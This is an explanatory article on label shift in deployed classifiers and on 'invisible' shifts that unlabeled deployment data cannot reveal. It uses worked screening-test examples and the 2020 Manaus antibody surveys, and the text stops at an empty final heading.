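# Changes in class-conditional distributions that unlabeled deployment data cannot reveal

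## Label shift and how it is checked without labels

Label shift, also called prior probability shift or target shift, is a change in how common the classes are between a classifier's training data and the data it receives in use, while the cases within each class look the same as before. Seasonal influenza is a standard example. More of a clinic's patients have influenza in winter than in summer, but the disease produces the same fever and cough. Under this assumption, an operator can correct a classifier using only new inputs, without new diagnoses. However, the inputs may not reveal that the assumption is false. When the cases within a class change in appearance, the overall mix of inputs may still be exactly what a change in class frequencies would have produced. Such a change is an invisible shift, and collecting more inputs does not help to find it.

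Hospitals face this problem in practice when a deployed model starts to raise more alarms than before. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used early-warning system for sepsis. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 9% of patients triggered an alert on a given day. Three weeks after it, 21% did, and daily alerts had risen by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

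The rise is harder to interpret because Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy. They point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients on the wards, and sepsis may well have been more common among them. But COVID-19 patients without sepsis may also have had vital signs and laboratory values that resembled those of sepsis. If sepsis had become more common, the model would need a new base rate, but if COVID-19 was being mistaken for sepsis, hospitals would need to use a different model or switch off the alerts.

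Confirmed diagnoses would help show whether the class-conditional distributions have changed, but they are often missing. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes true labels after deployment as frequently late, expensive or unobtainable. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Waiting for outcomes does not always help. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a systematic review, notes that a clinical system's advice may change the outcome it was meant to predict. If a doctor treats a patient because of an alert and the patient stays well, nobody learns whether the alert was right. Leaving some patients untreated for comparison could show this, but ethics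 and regulation limit that option.

### Source, target and two assumptions about change

The source is the labeled data that developers used to build and validate a classifier. The target is the deployment data, for which the operator sees only the inputs. An input, such as an X-ray or a set of laboratory values, is denoted x, and its true label is y. Probabilities are denoted p in the source and q in the target. The class prior, p(y) or q(y), is the share of cases that belong to a class; for a disease, it is the prevalence. The class-conditional distribution, p(x|y) or q(x|y), is the distribution of inputs within one class, such as the X-rays of patients with pneumonia.

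In these symbols, label shift means that q(y) differs from p(y) while q(x|y) = p(x|y) for every class. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of the patients in the training data had the disease. In January the same model flags 5% of patients. If pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in January as in August, the change is label shift. Season is a common cause of changed prevalence, and so is how a study selects its patients, according to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on detecting early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus.

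In covariate shift, the better-known alternative, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, so q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x). An example is a clinic that begins to receive older patients, provided that a patient of a given age with given findings is as likely to have the disease as before.

Covariate shift and label shift can imply different probabilities for the same patient. Suppose the only input is whether the patient coughs. Under covariate shift, a cough indicates pneumonia as strongly during an epidemic as at any other time, so the model's probabilities need no correction. Under label shift, the probability of pneumonia given a cough rises with the prevalence of pneumonia, so the model's probabilities are too low during an epidemic. Lipton and colleagues, following 2012 work by Schölkopf and others, connect the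 choice of assumption to the direction of causation. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is the natural assumption in diagnosis. They concede that an unobserved variable that affects both x and y breaks both assumptions. A patient's age could do this if the records omit it, since age affects both the risk of pneumonia and how the lungs look.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of ignoring a change in prevalence. They trained neural networks for 30 medical image classification tasks, validated them on data with equally common classes, and then drew deployment sets in which the largest class was up to ten times as common as the smallest. Without recalibration, accuracy in deployment differed from accuracy in validation by as much as 18 percentage points. Recalibrating the models to the new prevalences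 reduced the expected cost of their decisions by 25% on average. Godau and colleagues also found that only one of 53 publications that had used some of the same data mentioned recalibration. Their method assumes that p(x|y) stays fixed. They state that this assumption excludes changes in how a disease manifests itself and in how clinics acquire the images. Such changes would make the method unsafe.

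### The consequence for unlabeled inputs

Whatever kind of shift has taken place, the target inputs are an average over the classes. By the law of total probability,

q(x) = Σ_y q(y) q(x|y).

Label shift allows one substitution. Since q(x|y) = p(x|y), the equation becomes

q(x) = Σ_y q(y) p(x|y).

Under label shift, the distribution of target inputs is a mixture of the source class-conditional distributions, which means a weighted average with non-negative weights that sum to one. The weights are q(y) for the target inputs and p(y) for the source inputs, which are a mixture of the same components. Lecestre (2026) sets up the problem this way in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*. Label shift implies nothing else about the distribution of unlabeled inputs, because label shift with the right weights would produce any mixture of the source components.

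Unlabeled data can show that the label shift assumption is false. For example, a blood test gives a low, medium or high reading. In the source data, the readings are 10% low, 30% medium and 60% high for patients with the disease, and 70% low, 20% medium and 10% high for healthy patients. If these distributions stay the same, between 20% and 30% of all readings will be medium, whatever the prevalence of the disease. If 40% of the readings in a large target sample are medium, the distribution has changed in at least one group, so label shift can be ruled out without diagnosing any of the target patients.

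The target distribution can be written as q(x, y) = q(x) q(y|x), where q(y|x), the labeling rule, is the probability of each label given the input. An unlimited supply of unlabeled inputs would reveal q(x) exactly but carry no information about the labeling rule. The label shift assumption fills this gap: combined with Bayes' rule, it gives q(y|x) = q(y) p(x|y) / q(x). Garg, Wu and colleagues state in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that the problem is underspecified without assumptions about the shift, and that several assumptions may fit the same observations but call for different actions.

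Even if label shift holds, identifying the target class priors requires one more condition. A quantity is identified if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. Garg and colleagues and Lecestre both show that the target priors are identified when the source class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. With two classes, the two distributions only need to differ. For example, if two strains of a virus produce identical X-rays, it is impossible to tell from any number of X-rays which strain is spreading.

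### Black-box shift estimation

In principle one could estimate every p(x|y) from the source and look for the weights that best reproduce the target inputs. With images this is impractical, because the distribution of an X-ray over its thousands of pixels is far too complex to estimate well. Lipton and colleagues avoid the difficulty by replacing the input with the output of a classifier. Their method, black-box shift estimation, treats the classifier as a fixed function that turns each x into a predicted class ŷ. If the inputs within a class have the same distribution in source and target, so do the outputs within that class:

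q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y).

The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Run the classifier on labeled source cases that it did not see in training, and record how often it gives each output for cases of each true class. The resulting table of p(ŷ|y) is the confusion matrix.
2. Run the same classifier, unchanged, on the unlabeled target inputs, and record the frequency q(ŷ) of each output.
3. Write one equation per output: q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y). With k classes this gives k linear equations in k unknowns, the target priors.
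4. Solve the system by inverting the confusion matrix. The solution is the estimate of q(y), and dividing it by p(y) gives a weight for each class.

Lipton and colleagues correct the classifier by retraining it with each source case counted in proportion to the weight of its class, so that the class frequencies in the training data resemble those in the target. Sampling error can make the estimated weight of a rare class negative, in which case they set it to zero.

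The method requires label shift to hold, along with two other conditions. Every class in the target must also occur in the source, because the confusion matrix cannot describe a disease that is missing from the validation data. The confusion matrix must also be invertible, which it is not if, for example, the classifier gives the same outputs in the same proportions for two different classes. An operator can check invertibility on source data before deployment. The classifier does not need to be highly accurate or produce calibrated probabilities, as long as its biases are the same in the target as in the source.

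Accuracy does affect how much data the method needs. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability and enough source data, the error in the estimated weights ŵ satisfies

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where w is the vector of true weights, n the number of labeled source cases, m the number of target inputs and c a constant. The quantity σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix (in the version that tabulates joint frequencies of output and class), and it approaches zero as the matrix approaches one that has no inverse. The bound shrinks as both samples grow. With a poor classifier it shrinks from a much higher starting point, and Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, warns that inversion can turn small fluctuations in an estimated matrix into large errors in the priors. None of this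 mathematics covers the case in which p(x|y) has changed. More data then bring the estimate closer to a number that need not be the prevalence.

Epidemiologists published a forerunner of the black-box estimator in 1966, for comparing a screening test with a reference test. Lipton and colleagues learned of it after submitting their paper. Kimura calls the modern version the default baseline in studies of label shift. Its main competitor fits the priors by maximum likelihood, usually with an iterative procedure called expectation-maximization. Zhang (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, calls the two approaches dominant. The maximum-likelihood method uses the classifier's full probabilities, while the basic black-box method uses only its final decisions. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, the maximum-likelihood method's mean squared error was two to ten times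 lower, depending on the size of the shift. It still relies on the label shift assumption as much as the black-box method does.

### A worked example

Consider a test for a disease with a prevalence of 18% in the source. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease who test positive, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease who test negative, is 95%. Among 1,000 source patients the expected counts are these:

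| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive output | 162 | 41 | 203 |
| Negative output | 18 | 779 | 797 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The test is positive for 20.3% of patients, and its accuracy is (162 + 779) / 1,000, or 94.1%.

Some months later, 47.5% of the outputs in the target are positive. Write π for the unknown prevalence there. Under label shift the sensitivity and specificity carry over, and the share of positives is

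0.475 = 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π).

Subtracting 0.05 from both sides leaves 0.425 = 0.85π, so the estimated prevalence is 50%. The raw share of positives overstates prevalence in the source, where false positives outnumber missed cases, and understates it in the target, where missed cases outnumber false positives. With 10,000 target patients, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.6 percentage points if the sensitivity and specificity are treated as exact.

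Under the same assumption, accuracy in the target should be 92.5%, the average of 90% and 95%. A positive result should also be correct in 94.7% of cases, compared with 79.8% in the source, even though the test is the same.

The divisor 0.85 is the sensitivity plus the specificity minus one. If both were 55%, the divisor would be 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the share of positive outputs would become an error of ten points in the estimated prevalence. Label shift can only explain a share of positive outputs between 5%, when nobody has the disease, and 90%, when everybody does. Each share in that range corresponds to exactly one prevalence, so the calculation returns a plausible answer even if the sensitivity is no longer 90%.

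### From a good fit to a diagnosis of label shift

Lipton and colleagues tested their estimator on standard image collections, including handwritten digits, and created the shift by sampling some classes more often than others. Godau and colleagues did the same with medical images. Resampling by class doesn't change the distribution of images within each class, so label shift held by construction. The results are good evidence that the corrections work when label shift holds, but they don't show how often it holds in a clinic.

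A more cautious operator would check the inputs before applying the correction. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that automates such a check for medical images. The program compares the target set with a reference set, using the classifier's outputs and image features extracted by a separate neural network. When it detects a difference, it estimates the target prevalence, resamples the reference set to match, and compares the image features again. If no significant difference remains, it classifies the shift as a change in prevalence.

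The derivation above shows that under label shift, the target inputs are a mixture of the source class-conditional distributions. It does not show the converse, that label shift holds whenever the target inputs are such a mixture. Attributing a good fit to label shift relies on the converse, and an operator who makes this natural attribution will go on to recalibrate the classifier.

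## A screening test whose sensitivity falls while its inputs stay the same

The test in the worked example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 18% of source patients have the disease. Suppose that the prevalence rises to 30% in the target and that the disease itself also changes. In the target, 60% of diseased patients look like the diseased patients in the source. The other 40% look like healthy people, which means that their inputs follow the source distribution for patients without the disease. Healthy people look the same as before. With y = 1 for disease and y = 0 for no disease,

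q(x|1) = 0.6 p(x|1) + 0.4 p(x|0) and q(x|0) = p(x|0).

Averaging over the two classes gives the distribution of target inputs:

q(x) = 0.3 [0.6 p(x|1) + 0.4 p(x|0)] + 0.7 p(x|0) = 0.18 p(x|1) + 0.82 p(x|0) = p(x).

The weights 0.18 and 0.82 are the source priors, so the source and target inputs have the same joint distribution over all measurements, not only the same averages.

The test is positive for 90% of the diseased patients who look diseased and for 5% of those who look healthy. Its sensitivity in the target is therefore 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 56%, while its specificity remains 95%. Among 1,000 target patients the expected counts are these:

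| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive output | 168 | 35 | 203 |
| Negative output | 132 | 665 | 797 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 94.1% to 83.3%, but the test is still positive for 20.3% of patients. Black-box shift estimation uses that share to estimate the prevalence as (0.203 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 18%. An operator would conclude that nothing has changed and leave the test alone.

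Negative results become much less reliable. The test missed 18 cases per 1,000 patients in the source and misses 132 in the target, so the share of negative results that are correct falls from 97.7% to 83.4%. Positive results become slightly more reliable, rising from 79.8% to 82.8% correct, because there are fewer healthy people to produce false positives. A hospital that follows up only its positive results would see a small improvement.

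*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting failures in models for tabular data, gives a formula that separates these effects. The loss of accuracy is the average of (r − 1)ℓ over the source distribution, where ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and r = q(x, y) / p(x, y) is how many times as common a case is in the target as in the source. Here the missed cases add 11.4 percentage points to the loss, and the decline in false positives subtracts 0.6. The operator cannot calculate r from the inputs alone because it depends on the labels.

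The change also affects the probabilities for individual patients. Bayes' rule gives

q(1|x) = p(1|x) + (0.12 / 0.82) p(0|x).

The model's probabilities are least accurate for the patients with the lowest predicted risk. A patient with a 2% probability of disease according to the source data has a probability of about 16% in the target, whereas a probability of 90% rises only to 91%.

### What could cause it

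A milder variant of the disease could lower the test's sensitivity without changing its inputs. Suppose the old form still affects 18% of patients, and a new form affects another 12% without altering any of the blood values the test uses. The new form then accounts for 40% of all cases. The inputs stay the same without any coincidence, because patients with the new form have the blood values they would have had without the disease.

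A hospital could also change its reference standard, the procedure that doctors accept as settling the diagnosis, such as a biopsy or a laboratory culture. If the new standard is more sensitive, it may detect the disease in people whom the hospital would previously have declared healthy. This produces the figures in the example if the new standard reclassifies 120 of the 820 healthy people in every 1,000, regardless of their blood values. If it is more likely to reclassify people with particular blood values, the screening test's sensitivity will be different, but the inputs will still be the same because the patients have not changed.

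*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) tests image classifiers after moving the boundary of a category without altering the images. The old model classified 61.0% of the images correctly under the new definition. The paper's own method reached 87.1% with four newly labeled examples per changed concept.

### The same inputs at other prevalences

The prevalence of 30% was arbitrary. If b is the prevalence in the target and s is the share of diseased patients who look healthy, the inputs stay the same whenever b(1 − s) = 0.18. Each row below describes one such target.

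| True prevalence | Diseased patients who look healthy | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0% | 90.0% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 81.5% | 92.3% |
| 30% | 40% | 56.0% | 83.3% |
| 60% | 70% | 30.5% | 56.3% |
| 100% | 82% | 20.3% | 20.3% |

In every row, 20.3% of outputs are positive and the estimated prevalence is 18%. The inputs are consistent with the last row, although medical knowledge would rule it out for almost any disease.

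A shift can also go undetected when the inputs change. Suppose the prevalence rises to 50% and 40% of diseased patients again look healthy. The target inputs are then 30% diseased-looking and 70% healthy-looking, and 30.5% of outputs are positive. The operator notices the increase, finds that a prevalence of 30% fits the inputs exactly, and recalibrates the classifier to it. Under label shift, the original test would be 93.5% accurate, but its actual accuracy is 75.5%.

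### Target classes as mixtures of source classes

The same construction works for any number of classes. Let each target class be a mixture of source classes:

q(x|y) = Σ_j M_yj p(x|j).

The weight M_yj is the share of target class y that looks like source class j. Each row of the matrix M is non-negative and sums to one. Label shift is the case in which M is the identity matrix, so that every class looks like itself. Write b for the row of true target priors. The distribution of target inputs is

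q(x) = Σ_y b_y Σ_j M_yj p(x|j) = Σ_j (bM)_j p(x|j).

The entries of bM are also non-negative and sum to one. The target inputs are therefore a mixture of the source class-conditional distributions, whatever M is, and the weights of the mixture are bM. In the screening example, with disease first, the rows of M are (0.6, 0.4) and (0, 1), and b is (0.3, 0.7). Multiplying them gives

bM = (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0, 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1) = (0.18, 0.82).

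The outputs of a fixed classifier follow the same equation, with p(ŷ|j) in place of p(x|j). As the samples grow, the estimate from inverting the confusion matrix therefore approaches bM rather than b. A maximum-likelihood fit with accurate source probabilities also converges to bM if the source class-conditional distributions are linearly independent.

With k classes, M and b contain k² − 1 unknown numbers, but the target inputs determine only the k − 1 free numbers in bM. The operator therefore has one known number and three unknowns with two classes, and nine known numbers and 99 unknowns with ten. The label shift assumption makes the problem solvable by fixing all of M in advance.

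*Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) gives an example in which both target classes look like the positive class of the source. Both rows of M are then (1, 0), so bM is (1, 0) for every b. The target inputs perfectly match a source mixture with all the weight on the positive class, even though the label shift assumption is false. In the screening example, the test would return positive for 90% of patients and the estimated prevalence would be 100%, even if only a few patients had the disease.

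The estimated prevalence may also be correct even though the classifier has become much worse. Suppose the true prevalence is still 18%, but 41% of diseased patients now look healthy and 9% of healthy patients look diseased, perhaps because another infection affects the same blood values. Each group contains about 74 of every 1,000 patients, so the overall distribution of inputs stays the same. The estimate of 18% is still right, but sensitivity falls to 55% and accuracy to 81.6%. An independent survey would confirm the prevalence without revealing the problem.

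In the most extreme case, the two classes swap distributions. Diseased patients look like the healthy people in the source and vice versa, and the true prevalence is 82%. The rows of M are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so bM is again (0.18, 0.82). The sensitivity is 5%, the specificity 10% and the accuracy 5.9%. A real disease is unlikely to behave this way, but a software update that reverses the codes for "disease" and "no disease" in the records would have the same effect on the data.

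### Every labeling rule gives a possible target

Mixing source classes produces many invisible shifts, but there are others. To describe all of them, start from the target inputs and attach labels. Take any q(x) that is a mixture of the source class-conditional distributions. For each input, choose any probabilities for the classes that sum to one, and call them q(y|x). The product

q(x, y) = q(x) q(y|x)

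is never negative, and summing it over the classes gives back q(x). It is therefore a valid target distribution with the required inputs. Its class priors and class-conditional distributions follow from the choice:

q(y) = Σ_x q(x) q(y|x) and q(x|y) = q(x) q(y|x) / q(y),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous inputs. Conversely, every target with these inputs has some labeling rule, so the procedure leaves none out. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, make the same point: even exact knowledge of p(x, y) and q(x) leaves q(y|x) free to shift arbitrarily. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) refers to the whole collection of possible targets as the unrestricted consistent set.

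When prevalence is 18%, the blood test gives 59.2% low readings, 21.8% medium and 19.0% high. A labeling rule assigns a probability of disease to each of the three readings, and each probability can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. All the targets below have this distribution of readings.

| Target | Disease if low | Disease if medium | Disease if high | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 3% | 25% | 57% | 18% |
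| 40% of diseased patients look healthy | 17% | 36% | 63% | 30% |
| Classes trade places | 97% | 75% | 43% | 82% |
| Disease at medium readings only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 21.8% |

No mixture of the two source groups can produce the last row. Every diseased patient in that row has a medium reading, but only 20% to 30% of the readings in any mixture are medium.

Only one labeling rule for these readings satisfies label shift, ignoring differences on inputs that never occur. Every other rule describes an invisible shift. The source class-conditional distributions are linearly independent here, so under label shift only one set of priors fits the readings, and Bayes' rule then determines q(y|x). If the distributions were not linearly independent, more than one set of priors could fit, and several labeling rules could satisfy label shift.

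The test's accuracy also ranges from 0% to 100% across the possible targets, even though their inputs are the same. It is 100% if all and only the people who test positive have the disease, which makes the prevalence 20.3%, and 0% if all and only the people who test negative have it, which makes the prevalence 79.7%.

### Why no test on the inputs can find the change

A better statistical test of the label shift assumption would not detect an invisible shift. A test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it rejects the assumption when label shift holds, and its power against a particular violation is the probability that it rejects the assumption when that violation has occurred. For an invisible shift, its power equals its false-alarm rate.

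The proof compares two targets with the same input distribution q(x), one where label shift holds and one where an invisible shift has occurred. The operator observes data D, consisting of n labeled source cases and m unlabeled target inputs.

1. The source cases come from p(x, y) whichever target is the real one.
2. The target inputs come from q(x) whichever target is the real one.
3. D therefore has the same probability distribution in both cases. Call it L.
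4. A test is a rule φ that assigns to each possible D a probability φ(D) of rejecting the assumption.
5. The false-alarm rate is the average of φ(D) under L. The power is also the average of φ(D) under L, so they are the same number.

The argument holds for any sizes n and m. A test that limits false alarms to 5% under every label shift therefore has at most 5% power against any invisible shift. Rejecting the assumption at random 5% of the time, without using the data, would work equally well.

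*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* contains a version of this proof in terms of errors. If the two targets are equally likely beforehand, every decision based on the inputs is wrong half the time. If they have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the best strategy is to always choose the likelier target, and this strategy is wrong 10% of the time no matter how many inputs arrive. The proof holds even if the inputs are not independent, as long as the whole sequence has the same distribution under both targets.

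The argument covers randomized tests, because φ(D) may be any probability between 0 and 1. It also covers tests that run continuously. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, makes this point about stock-ranking models, using as an example a CUSUM monitor, which adds up deviations over time and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The time of the first alarm depends only on the sequence of inputs. If an invisible shift leaves the distribution of that sequence unchanged, it also leaves the distribution of the alarm time unchanged, whether the monitor checks daily or monthly.

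A neural network trained to recognise harmful shifts cannot tell which target is real either, because its output depends only on its training data, its random starting values and the inputs it receives, all of which have the same distribution under both targets. This holds even if the training data include other hospitals, although such data may help the network recognise other kinds of change. The same reasoning applies to any summary of the inputs. Sanderink shows that no mean, median, quantile or variance of a model's scores can separate the two cases better than chance, at any sample size.

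The proof applies only to the inputs the operator records. If the hospital starts measuring a second blood marker that is raised in the diseased patients who otherwise look healthy, the shift may become visible. An operator who keeps only the positive and negative outputs, however, cannot detect some changes that would be obvious in the full blood values.

A few diagnoses from the target would be much more useful than additional inputs. In the screening example, about two of 100 randomly chosen patients with negative outputs would have the disease in the source, compared with about 17 in the target. The hospital could find the problem by reviewing records for an afternoon, if someone had examined those patients with the reference standard.

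### Changes that are almost invisible

Real diseases will rarely leave the inputs exactly unchanged, since patients with a mild variant may differ very slightly from healthy people. The proof extends to such cases if one measures how far the input distribution is from what label shift would produce. The usual measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

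*Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) states the standard result that links this distance to testing. For any test, randomized or not, the false-alarm rate and the probability of missing the change add up to at least one minus the distance between the distributions of the observed data. Since the power is one minus the probability of a miss,

power ≤ false-alarm rate + distance.

Let d be the distance for a single input, measured from the target distribution to a mixture that label shift could have produced. For m independent inputs, an inequality in *Lower bounds for trace reconstruction* (2018) implies that the distance between the two samples is at most 1 − (1 − d)^m, which is never more than md. The labeled source cases add nothing, because they have the same distribution either way. The bound for the whole sample is therefore

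power ≤ false-alarm rate + md.

If d = 0.00001 and m = 1,000, the inputs add at most 0.01 to the power, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the change at most 6% of the time.

Unlike an exactly invisible shift, a shift with a fixed positive d becomes detectable with enough data. The amount needed depends on the form of the difference. If one target patient in 100,000 has a blood value that never occurs in the source, the first such patient reveals the change, and a sample of a few hundred thousand will almost certainly include one. If the difference is a slight increase in values that are already common, distinguishing it from random variation takes a much larger sample. *Lower bounds for trace reconstruction* shows that a sample on the order of 1/d² is always sufficient when both distributions are known. For d = 0.00001, that is on the order of ten billion inputs.

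In a less extreme and more realistic version of the screening example, the diseased patients who look healthy differ from healthy people by a total variation distance of 0.01. They make up 12% of all target patients, so d is 0.12 × 0.01, or 0.0012. The bound md exceeds one after about 830 patients and no longer rules anything out, but detection is still difficult. If the difference is spread evenly, one half of the range of blood values becomes slightly more common and the other half slightly less. The operator's best method is then roughly to count the patients in each half. With 1,000 patients, the share in each half shifts by 0.12 percentage points, while its standard error is 1.6 points. Detecting the change 80% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 5% would take about 1.1 million patients, even if the operator knew the source distributions exactly.

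The test would miss about 44% of cases throughout that time. A small distance between input distributions does not limit the harm, because accuracy depends on the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the loss of accuracy is at most twice the total variation distance between the joint distributions. In the original screening example, that distance is 0.12 and accuracy falls by 0.108, although the distance between the input distributions is zero.

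## Antibody surveys in Manaus, where the test lost sensitivity over time

In 2020, researchers tested roughly 900 donations a month from the blood bank in Manaus, a Brazilian city of more than two million people, for antibodies to SARS-CoV-2. After the usual correction for test errors, they estimated that 52% of the city had caught the virus by June and 30% by August. The true share of people who had ever caught it could not have fallen like that. The estimates fell because antibodies fade, which made the test less sensitive.

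*Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon* (Buss, Prete and colleagues, 2020) reported the survey in *Science*. Most of the monthly counts below come from its September 2020 preprint, *COVID-19 herd immunity in the Brazilian Amazon*, whose estimates differ slightly from the final ones. The class is whether a blood donor has ever had the virus. The input is the reading from an Abbott antibody assay, which the company counts as positive at 1.4 or above. The source data are blood samples from people whose infection status was known, and each month's donations are a target.

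### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction for an imperfect test in 1978. If q(+) is the share of positive results in a survey, the estimated prevalence is

π̂ = (q(+) + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the calculation from the worked example, where the divisor was 0.85. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in the same way, by taking

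q(+) = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π),

and solving for π. The sensitivity and specificity come from people of known status, so applying them to a survey assumes label shift, at least for the test's results. Epidemiologists word the condition differently. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the correction needs unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy for the application at hand.

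In June, 421 of 909 donors in Manaus, or 46.3%, tested positive. Weighting the donors to match the city's population by age and sex reduced this to 43.8%. The specificity was 99.9%, because only one of 821 donations from February, before the city's first confirmed case, tested positive. With a sensitivity of 84.5%, the estimated prevalence is (0.438 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.845 + 0.999 − 1), or 51.8%.

### Four groups of patients, four sensitivities

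Buss and colleagues measured the assay's sensitivity in four groups, all from São Paulo, so they could have used a figure other than 84.5%. The last two columns show the weighted positive rates in Manaus, corrected with the Rogan-Gladen formula using each sensitivity.

| Group | Sensitivity | June estimate | August estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients, 20 to 33 days after symptoms began | 91.8% | 47.7% | 27.7% |
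| Patients with milder disease, early in recovery | 84.5% | 51.8% | 30.1% |
| Patients from the same milder group, 50 to 131 days after symptoms began | 80.4% | 54.4% | 31.6% |
| Blood donors in July | 77.4% | 56.5% | 32.9% |

An infected person's antibody reading therefore depended on how ill they had been and how long ago they were infected. Some people never developed detectable antibodies, and others lost them over time. Validation studies often recruit the sickest patients, which makes a test look more sensitive than it will be in a general survey, a problem epidemiologists call spectrum bias.

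Buss and colleagues chose the milder patients early in recovery to include infections that never produce detectable antibodies in the sensitivity estimate, and to measure sensitivity before many people had lost their antibodies. Those patients all had symptoms, but most infected blood donors had none. Sensitivity among donors may therefore have been below 84.5% from the start, in which case even the June estimate was too low.

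The figure for blood donors is less certain than the others, because nobody knew which donors had been ill. The researchers tested 1,000 donations with both the Abbott assay and a Roche assay whose signal fades more slowly. The Abbott assay was positive for 103, and the Roche assay for another 30, so the Abbott assay's estimated sensitivity was 103/133, or 77.4%. Infected donors who tested negative on both assays are missing from the 133, which raises the estimate, while any false positives among the extra 30 lower it.

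### The monthly results

| Month | Positive / tested | Positive, weighted by age and sex | Corrected for test errors | Corrected for waning as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 46 / 829 | 4.1% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| May | 359 / 900 | 37.4% | 44.2% | 45.9% |
| June | 421 / 909 | 43.8% | 51.8% | 64.8% |
| July | 418 / 1,145 | 33.9% | 40.0% | 66.1% |
| August | 242 / 881 | 25.5% | 30.1% | 66.1% |

In the *Science* version, the estimate corrected only for test errors peaks at 52.5% in June and falls to 25.8% by October. Also correcting for antibody waning raises the October estimate to 76.0%.

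The difference also affected estimates of how deadly the virus was and how close Manaus was to herd immunity. Buss and colleagues used confirmed deaths and the June prevalence to estimate that the virus killed 0.17% of the people it infected in Manaus. With August's uncorrected prevalence of 30.1%, the same deaths would have given about 0.3%. Simple epidemic models put the threshold for herd immunity, the share of immune people above which an epidemic shrinks, at 60% to 67% for this virus. The uncorrected August figure is about half of that, and the corrected one is around the threshold.

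### Why a single month's positive rate looked normal

Under label shift, the Abbott assay's positive rate can be anywhere from 0.1%, when nobody has had the virus, to 84.5%, when everybody has. The 25.5% positive rate in August is well within that range. It is equally consistent with a city where 30.1% have had the virus and the sensitivity is still 84.5%, and one where 66.1% have had it and the sensitivity has fallen to 38.5%. In the second case, about 54% of previously infected donors test like people who never caught the virus, as in the screening example with the mild variant. A larger August sample would not have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

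The comparison with June rules out the first explanation only because we also know, from outside the readings, that a past infection cannot be undone. Even if the test found every past infection in June, 43.7% of the population had been infected by then. Those people still counted as ever infected in August, so the test's sensitivity in August was at most 58%, apart from sampling error. Chance does not explain the decline, since the 95% confidence intervals for the weighted positive rates were 39.6% to 48.0% in June and 22.2% to 29.1% in August.

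Whether the readings satisfy label shift depends on how the class is defined. If the class were people with detectable antibodies on a given day, the decline would be real, and an ordinary change in prevalence could explain it.

A change in who gave blood could also have lowered the positive rate. The blood bank turned away people with a positive PCR test (which detects the virus) or a clinical diagnosis of COVID-19, so wider testing might have excluded more previously infected people. Buss and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter, because only 2.7% of Manaus residents reported having had a PCR test by September.

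Repeated tests of the same people provided more direct evidence. Among 104 recovering patients with PCR-confirmed infections who gave blood twice, readings declined between the two samples. For the 88 whose first sample was positive, the average rate of decline corresponded to a half-life of 106 days. At that rate, a reading of 3.9 falls below the cutoff of 1.4 after about five months, and a reading of 2.0 does so in less than two. Because these patients were known to have been infected, their second samples were in effect newly labeled data, and they showed that the distribution of readings among infected people had shifted.

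### What the full readings showed

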